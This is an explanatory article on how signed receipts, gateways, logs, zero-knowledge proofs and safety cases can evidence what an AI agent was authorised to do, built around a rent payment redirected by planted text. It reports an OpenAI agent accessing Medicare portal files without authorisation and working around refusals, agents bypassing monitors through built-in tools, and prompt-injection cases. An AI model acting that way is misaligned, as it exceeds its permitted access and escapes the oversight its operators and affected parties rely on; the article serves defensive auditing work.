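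### Two commands with the same hash

No comparison helps if the adapter loses information before CATP computes the hash. Zhou gave the Codex adapter two lists of command-line arguments for printf, which prints text. One list contained the single argument "a b", and the other contained "a" and "b" as separate arguments. When run directly, printf prints "a b" for the first list and "ab" for the second. The adapter joined the arguments with spaces, so both lists produced the same normalised action and the same hash.

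If the command deletes files, one list might delete a file named "old report" and the other two files named "old" and "report". Both would produce the same receipt, so the auditor couldn't tell which command the monitor had approved.

Zhou wrote these inputs by hand and didn't show that Codex currently produces them or that an attacker could exploit them. The version of CATP with the five added comparisons still has the problem.

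### Who signs, and who could lie

CATP signs receipts on the computer where the agent runs, so its evidence is only as reliable as the agent software, the operating system and the protection of the signing key. Anyone who controls that computer can have CATP sign a false record or keep a payment out of the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on this weakness, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. If a payment is never recorded in a hash chain, the chain is still consistent, so checking it does not reveal the omission.

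*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the authorisation decision to a gateway, a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for. The user authenticates every message with a secret key, and each tool call has to refer to the latest verified message. The gateway checks the call against its policy and records the decision in a hash-chained log. Someone who takes over the agent's computer can't change the policy or the log.

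The gateway's operator could still invent a message from the user, because aiAuthZ authenticates messages with a keyed hash and the gateway has the user's key. An auditor faces the same problem with macaroons. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for anyone who needs evidence against the operator.

aiAuthZ also issues receipts as QR codes, so that they remain readable in a screenshot or a compressed image. In tests with eight kinds of image handling, 94 per cent still verified on average, and the verifier accepted none of 25 codes made with a wrong key. However, the code covers only the user, the message's identifier and a hash of the message. In the rent example, it would prove to someone who trusts the gateway that the user asked for a payment to A-100. It wouldn't contain the agent's later call to pay B-666, which would be in the gateway's log.

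A call that never reaches the gateway is missing from that log too. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted aiAuthZ. The best remedy is to keep the passwords for outside services on the gateway, which adds them only to approved calls. The agent could still use a built-in tool, but it couldn't log in to an outside service such as a bank.

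Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service that receives the call sign the receipt. In the rent example that is the bank. The protocol, called Sello, works like this:

1. The agent's token contains the user's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The bank checks the token, then makes or refuses the payment.
3. It writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
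4. The user searches the log for a hash of the token, then checks and decrypts the receipts.

The operator can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the bank's signing key. The bank could issue a false one, alone or with the operator, and the receipt wouldn't reveal this. Someone who stole the bank's key could also backdate receipts. Figuera therefore has the user compare when the public log added the receipt with when the bank revoked the key. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

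Sello produces no receipt when an agent deletes files on its own computer, because no outside service takes part. The public log's operator might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and each of the ten would still pass every check. The user could download the whole log to find the rest, or services could publish each receipt in several logs.

The cryptography is fast, taking about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one, not counting network delays. Adoption is the greater obstacle. When Figuera wrote in May 2026, no service issued Sello receipts, and none had much reason to.

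| Who signs | Who could lie | What can stay invisible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own computer (CATP) | Anyone who controls that computer or its key | Calls that bypass the hook, and deleted entries at the end of the log |
| A separate gateway (aiAuthZ) | The gateway's operator | Calls that don't go through the gateway |
| The receiving service (Sello) | The service | Actions without a participating service, and receipts that the public log doesn't return |

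The bank's receipt doesn't replace the monitor's, because the bank knows what it received and paid but may not know whether the user's own policy allowed the payment.

### Deleted entries and external anchors

As with any hash chain, an operator could delete the payment to B-666 and every later entry without being noticed, unless an outsider already has a checkpoint of the longer log. Giving an outsider such a checkpoint is called *anchoring*.

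CATP's checkpoints contain the number of entries and a *Merkle root*, a single hash computed from all of them. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Hashing a log of 400 entries in pairs until one root hash remains takes nine rounds. The checkpoint that records this root is less than 200 bytes long, however many entries there are. An auditor who has kept the checkpoint can later ask for the first 400 entries, recompute the root and compare it with the recorded one to check whether the entries have changed.

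Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints after entries 200 and 400:

| What happened to the log | CATP's own check | Auditor with the 400-entry checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cut to 550 entries | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cut to 350 entries | Accepts | Detects the deletion |
| Entry 100 altered | Detects the change | Detects the change |

If the payment to B-666 was entry 590, the checkpoint wouldn't reveal that it had been deleted. A receipt for that entry would reveal it, if the user had kept a copy. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* returns a receipt after each decision, but sends it to the environment where the agent runs, so someone has to save it elsewhere.

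More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed, but only if the checkpoints reach the outsider. If the connection fails for a day, the operator can delete that day's entries unnoticed. CATP prepares checkpoints but doesn't include a program that publishes them regularly, and Zhou didn't measure the overhead or delay of publication.

The outsider could be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* warns that a log in the operator's domain still requires trust in the operator, even if the logging software only allows additions. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, anchor an agent's log on a blockchain in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. They explicitly don't aim for a complete record. An anchor preserves what the log contained at that moment, including any false entries, and can't reveal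 a payment that the software never recorded.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A payment log contains personal data, which a company may have a legal duty to erase, but deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain would look like tampering.

aiAuthZ avoids this by storing the content of messages and tool calls in encrypted form and leaving the encrypted data out of the chain. Each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry about the redaction. The chain still passes verification because none of the hashed fields has changed.

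After that, an auditor can confirm that the gateway made a certain decision about some content, but can no longer check whether the decision was right. If the user has kept a copy of the original message, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash.

Anyone else with access to the log can do the same with a guess. Kodathala uses a plain SHA-256 hash of each message, so someone who suspects that a message said "pay 900 euros to A-100" could confirm it after the erasure. They could also try every possible account number. A long random value, hashed together with the message and erased with it, would prevent such guesses. The reasons for decisions also stay in the log. One of Kodathala's examples contains the path of a file that the agent wasn't allowed to open, and a person's name in a reason would stay there too.

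Nobody can delete a Sello receipt from the public log. The user could destroy the private key, but this would make all of their receipts unreadable.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

To recheck a decision, an auditor normally needs the policy and the details of the request, which a company might not want to reveal. For example, its agent may have a spending limit that suppliers shouldn't know about. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The agent could use one to prove that a payment is within its limit while keeping the limit secret. The auditor also doesn't have to trust the monitor's "allow", because the proof shows that the policy's conditions hold.

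To create such a proof, software first has to turn the policy into arithmetic. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a translation in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

| Condition | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- |
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |

Suppose the policy allows payments to account 100 of either 900 or 450 euros. With p for the payee and a for the amount, the condition becomes:

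(p − 100)² + (a − 900)² × (a − 450)² = 0

A payment of 900 euros to account 100 gives zero. The same amount sent to account 666 gives 566², or 320,356, so that payment breaks the policy. A cryptographic proof system can show that the agent knows values of p and a that give zero, without disclosing them.

Gabbay points out that such a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one.

### The Groth16 prototype

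Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built their prototype with Groth16, a proof system with short proofs. Groth16 needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret random values from that setup could forge proofs. The agent proves statements about a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and a gateway checks the proof before the agent acts. The prototype covers their authorisation relation only in part:

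| Part | How the prototype handles it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BindPrincipal | The agent's secret key and a random value must hash to its public identifier | Implemented |
| BindRequest | One SHA-256 hash stands for the whole plan | Implemented for plans, without separate fields for resource and action |
| BindContext | Nothing | Open |
| SatisfyPolicy | A fixed rule is part of the proof program, and the statement has no policy identifier | Partial |
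| Freshness | The gateway remembers used nonces | Outside the proof |

The rule becomes 531 arithmetic constraints. Over 20 runs, creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds on average, after 62 milliseconds of preparation, and verifying one took about 309 milliseconds. A proof is 805 bytes. These times include starting the software, which probably accounts for most of the verification time. CATP has an optional Groth16 program with 13,284 constraints. Zhou measured less than one millisecond for its verification step alone, but with different software on a different computer.

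BindRequest's prototype uses only 531 constraints. Computing a SHA-256 hash inside a proof of this kind usually takes more than 20,000, so the prototype probably computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof would not establish that the published hash belongs to the plan that satisfied the policy. An agent might check a harmless plan against the policy and attach the hash of a different one. No independent expert has audited the prototype's proof program.

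The relation also doesn't specify who vouches for the agent's private attributes, such as its spending limit. Unless the policy requires an issuer's signature on them, an agent could enter a limit of 9,000 euros instead of 900 and still produce a valid proof.

An auditor who keeps the statement, the proof and the verification key can repeat the check years later, but can't tell from these whether the gateway accepted the same proof twice.

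### The approved payment and the executed payment

Even a flawless proof covers only the request that the agent described. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write this as another failed implication:

VerifyAuth(x, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

Here x is the public statement, π is the proof, q_auth is the approved request and q_exec is the request the software carries out. The agent could prove that paying A-100 is allowed and then pay B-666.

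Signed receipts also can't show that a call took place if the signer only approves calls. By default, aiAuthZ returns its decision and leaves the agent software to make the call. In Zhou's tests, Codex made one permitted file edit without notifying CATP afterwards. The log recorded the permission but not the edit, so Zhou had to check the file itself.

The gap narrows if the component that approves a call also carries it out, as the broker in *Names Are Not Objects* does. aiAuthZ can optionally forward approved calls itself. The agent then cannot change the payee after approval, but the auditor has to trust the component to send what it approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest another option, *remote attestation*, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about which program is running. This could show that the computer was running the approved payment software, but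 not that the software is free of bugs.

The auditor could also compare the monitor's receipt with one from the bank to detect a case where the monitor approved A-100 but the bank received B-666. The auditor would need the full request from both sides to compare the payee and the amount directly, because the hashes of the request would differ even for an honest payment. CATP hashes its adapter's version of a call, including which agent software made it, while a Sello service hashes the input it received.

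## What must hold for these records to support a safety claim?

An auditor can sometimes establish where one payment went by comparing receipts. An agent's operator usually wants to make a broader claim, such as that the user authorised everything important the agent did in April. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power support broad claims with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

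A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. In 2024 Anthropic adopted a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute under which a case covers one application in one environment. A case for an agent that pays household bills therefore doesn't cover the same agent running a company's payroll. Anthropic asked for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, rather than a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety, which it thought was probably infeasible.

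AI companies are only beginning to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines apply only to this training, not to deployment. They therefore don't cover a payment agent already in use, though their advice on keeping records is still relevant to one.

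The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system to pass. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that "building an argument for safety" can encourage motivated reasoning. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines let each of several senior reviewers veto a training run, but the reviewers listed in the report all work for OpenAI. It also helps to write down what would defeat each premise and have an outsider look for it.

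### The claim and its premises

Anyone who claims that "the principal authorised every consequential action that the agent took in April" must first define "consequential". Payments, outgoing messages, deletions and changes to account settings would be a reasonable list. If the list leaves out messages, the claim doesn't cover them, however good the records are.

The argument has six premises:

- Every consequential action passed through the reference monitor (complete mediation).
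- The policy permitted only what the principal meant to permit.
- The labels on the data were correct.
- Nobody misused the signing keys or tampered with the computer running the monitor.
- The log contains every decision.
- The software carried out exactly what the monitor approved.

The conclusion needs all of them. If p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities that each premise fails, then:

P(all six hold) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆)

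If each of the six premises has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all six hold is at least 70 per cent. If the failures are independent, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent, so the calculation mostly illustrates how fast small doubts add up. If a premise fails, a payment may still have been authorised, but the operator can no longer use the argument to show that it was.

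### Complete mediation and a complete log

If a payment bypasses the monitor, or the monitor approves it and then loses the entry, the bank statement will contain a payment that the log doesn't. The best evidence for both premises is therefore a comparison with records outside the operator's control. If the statement lists twelve payments by the agent in April and the log contains eleven permissions, something is wrong. This works only where another party keeps records, and there may be none if the agent deletes a file on its own computer.

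For mediation, the operator can also list every route by which the agent could affect the outside world, such as built-in tools, network connections and stored passwords, and show that each one is closed or leads through the monitor. Testers then look for a route missing from the list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a demanding version of this test for the company's training systems, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or escape other security boundaries. One working bypass defeats the premise, and so would leaving one of the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited on its default settings, because those settings don't include a policy check on argument values.

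To support the premise that the log is complete, the operator can number the entries and give checkpoints to an outsider. A gap in the numbering or a mismatch with a checkpoint would defeat that premise. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts so that nobody can edit them later, though this protects only the transcripts that reach the storage. The program that checks the log also needs testing, since CATP's verifier accepted five contradictory receipts before Zhou corrected it.

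### A policy that matches what the principal meant

A policy can work exactly as written and still permit something the principal never wanted. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to derive a policy's rules from the harm those rules should prevent. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from fields such as aviation for finding hazards in the interactions between parts of a system as well as in faulty parts.

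Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in an email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved.

The analysis starts from the people affected:

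1. List the stakeholders. Here they are the user and the other people invited to the meeting.
2. Write down what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others value timely news of changes.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
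6. Turn the requirements into rules that software outside the model can check.

For the calendar agent, one rule is that an email must exclude any data that is private to its recipient. Another is that every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each person attending. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four tiers, which would also suit the rent payment:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Possible rule for the rent agent |
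| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | Private details in an email to someone who may not see them | Payment to an account found only in a stranger's text |
| Require | One email to each person attending after a change | Payment to the landlord by the first of the month |
| Allow without asking | The first notification to each person | Up to 900 euros a month to A-100 |
| Ask the user | Including private information in an email | Payment to a new payee |

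To support this premise, the operator could present the steps that led from each loss to a rule, and sample calls that the principal has labeled acceptable or unacceptable. A permitted call that the principal rejects would show the premise is false, such as a 9,000-euro payment that passes because someone mistyped the limit. Doshi and colleagues think narrow agents are easier to secure, because precise requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do almost anything.

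They also modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose software checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the software quickly found a way for private data to reach an external email. With the rules, it found no violation, and safe sequences remained possible. The search would miss a leak that needs more steps than the limit, and the real tools might behave differently from the model. The researchers had not yet built the engine that would enforce the rules on a working agent. Their result is evidence for the policy's design, but an auditor would still need evidence that the operator's monitor enforced the policy in April.

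### Correct labels

The operator can support the labels by listing who can write to each field and sending test data through each channel to see which label it gets. Outside tools make this difficult. MCP, the standard for connecting tools, has only minimal, optional annotations for them. Doshi and colleagues propose three compulsory tags covering what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. A tag could also be "unsure", in which case the software would ask the user. A company can probably trust the tags on its own tools. For other people's tools, it would have to use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the tags.

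This premise fails if a stranger can fill in a field that is treated as trusted. Some attacks that got past AgentCap used fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Correct labels can also get lost when an agent summarises or saves text. Bhattarai and Vu call one version of this *provenance laundering*. An agent can restate a document's guess as fact when summarising it, and later analyses and recommendations then build on that supposed fact. In the rent example, the agent might summarise a stranger's text as "the landlord has changed banks" and later save "landlord's account: B-666" in its memory. If the software marks that memory as trusted, the premise is false even though the original bank record had the right label.

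### Keys, host and execution

An auditor also has to trust some of the operator's software. Bhattarai and Vu list the parts of their design that need this trust: the program that reads proposed actions, the policy engine, the labelling and flow checks, the adapters that turn approved actions into tool calls, and the log. They want these parts to work without a language model and to be small enough to inspect. Code reviews, remote attestation and a record of who had access to the keys would all support the case for trusting the software. That case would be much weaker if one administrator could change the policy and sign receipts alone. Stolen keys are harder to rule out, because a thief's signatures look the same as the operator's.

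*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM-based tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, governing rules that change between runs, and tampered descriptions that steer the analysis. The researchers derived a constraint from each hazard and tied the resulting principles to specific places in their code. An operator could examine a monitor in the same way. If the policy changed on 14 April, for instance, the safety case has to cover both versions.

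Evidence that the bank executed the payment that was approved can be a bank receipt with the full payee and amount, or a design in which the component that approves a payment also sends it. If a payment was approved for A-100 but the bank recorded it for B-666, the premise is false for that payment and in doubt for others that went through the same software.

### The Medicare portal

A claim about a past month can seem sound but prove false much later. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's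 deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
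| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The government announces the access | 97 |

(Some reports give 18 June for the access, which was still the date in the United States.)

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found its agents' unauthorised access in June through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Apparently nobody knew about the access on 1 July, so OpenAI could have claimed then that its agents had done nothing unauthorised in June without knowing that the claim was false. The records were of no use to Australia until someone searched them. The government's own systems hadn't detected the access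 either, so a comparison with the other side's records can also fail. A safety case should therefore state when and how the operator searched the records, and what it will do if a later search finds something.

Live monitoring would shorten the delay. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend alerting a person on call and automatically pausing training runs if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

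In this case, OpenAI could give its agent a research task, but it had no right to grant access to a government agency's non-public files. A principal cannot delegate authority it does not have, so anyone making a safety case also has to show that the principal had the authority it passed on.

### The EU's logging duty

Some operators will need logs to comply with the law. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by its provider and the organisation using it. For one group of biometric systems, the law also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

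The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services. It starts on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The general starting date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it.

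An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that only pays a household's rent probably wouldn't. Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or the origin of argument values. An operator could therefore comply with it and still lack most of the evidence for the April claim.

### From authorised to safe

Even if all six premises hold and the principal authorised every consequential action in April, the agent may still have done harm. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorization security*, which means preventing forbidden actions, from *overall safety*, which also covers harm through permitted ones. For example, a user with permission to send email could have the agent send their landlord threats every hour. The records would show valid authority for each message, because requiring the principal's authorisation doesn't prevent harm that the principal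 wants to cause.

Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Reading private files and publishing code are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. A rule about the sequence could prevent this, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the sequence.

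Trusted data can be false. If a fault at the bank makes the user's balance appear as 2,000 euros when it is 200, the agent may pay the rent and overdraw the account. The label on the balance is still correct, because the number came from the bank.

An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. After reading the planted text, it might tell the user, "Your landlord now uses B-666, so please pay there yourself." The monitor has nothing to block, and the user may send the money. Some attacks that succeeded against AgentCap targeted only the text shown to the user. Bhattarai and Vu suggest labelling the reply channel and restricting which sources may feed into it, but they don't claim that this would make free text safe.

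Many records also depend on a user clicking "approve", perhaps out of habit after many similar requests. Even an attentive user may approve less than the log records. In the calendar example, the user answered "Yes, sure" to moving a meeting and never saw a question about disclosing the appointment. An operator could record the exact message shown and how long it stayed on the screen, and occasionally insert a test payment that the user should refuse. If the user approves the test payments too, their approvals of real requests are poor evidence.

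Finally, the claim covers only actions the agent took. An agent that never paid the user's rent would satisfy it, even though the user might lose the flat. A rule that requires a payment, like the one in the table above, handles such omissions better than any check on proposed calls.

### Limits on authority and misaligned models

Defenders of strict limits can reply that the limits hold whatever caused the bad call. Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem about their monitor. Let σ be the function that decides on an action a with given parameters in a given context. Then:

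if σ(a, parameters, context) = deny, no output of the model can make a run

The theorem requires that σ be implemented correctly, without a language model, and that every action pass through it. Under those conditions, the reason for the call doesn't matter. The monitor refuses a payment to B-666 whether the model followed planted text, made a mistake or is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Nobody has to detect the misalignment first, which is a large advantage because that is difficult.

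Tokens can also put a number on the worst case. If the agent has no other way to pay, then:

money it can send ≤ sum over tokens of (number of uses × maximum amount)

With a single-use token for 900 euros to A-100, even a hostile model can send at most 900 euros, and only to the landlord.

Provenance labels offer less protection when the danger comes from the model rather than from the data it reads. In FIDES, a call inherits its label from the material the model has read. If a misaligned model read only the user's request and came up with payee B-666 by itself, FIDES would label the call as trusted. A token or a payee list that permits only A-100 would still stop the payment.

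A misaligned model can also do damage within its limits, for example by wording a permitted email to mislead the landlord. The theorem doesn't cover such choices.

A capable model might attack the limits themselves. When the Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment). It now combines sandboxing with monitoring, alignment and other controls, so that one failure doesn't remove all protection. An operator who relies on the theorem should assume that the model may try to defeat complete mediation.

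### How to read a test with no successful attacks

Bhattarai and Vu propose zero executed policy violations on prompt-injection benchmarks as one criterion of success. How much reassurance a zero gives depends on the number of trials. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

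(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 949 | 0.32% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. PACE's test against an adaptive attacker had 30 cases, and AgentCap's test with GPT-5.4 had 949. (Li and colleagues give 11.4 per cent for PACE, which matches the Wilson formula for a two-sided interval.)

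The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But a rate of 0.32 per cent would fit the AgentCap result, and at that rate an agent that reads 10,000 poisoned records a year would follow about 32 of them. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer describes this problem as failures too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

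The trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. For example, AgentDojo's original banking cases share only nine attacker goals. If all cases with the same goal had the same outcome, there would in effect be nine trials, and the upper bound would be 28 per cent.

These bounds do not apply to a new attack method, because p is the success rate of the tested attacks against the tested system. The new method has its own success rate, and with no trials of it (n = 0), any value from 0 to 100 per cent fits the evidence. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor attacks to a particular defence. Progent, for example, stopped far more attacks in its developers' tests than in a later evaluation that used a different model and different attacks.

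These bounds matter less for a lookup in a fixed payee list, because rewording the planted text can't change the result. An attacker would have to get B-666 added to the list or find a way to pay without the lookup. A count of blocked injections doesn't measure how hard either is.
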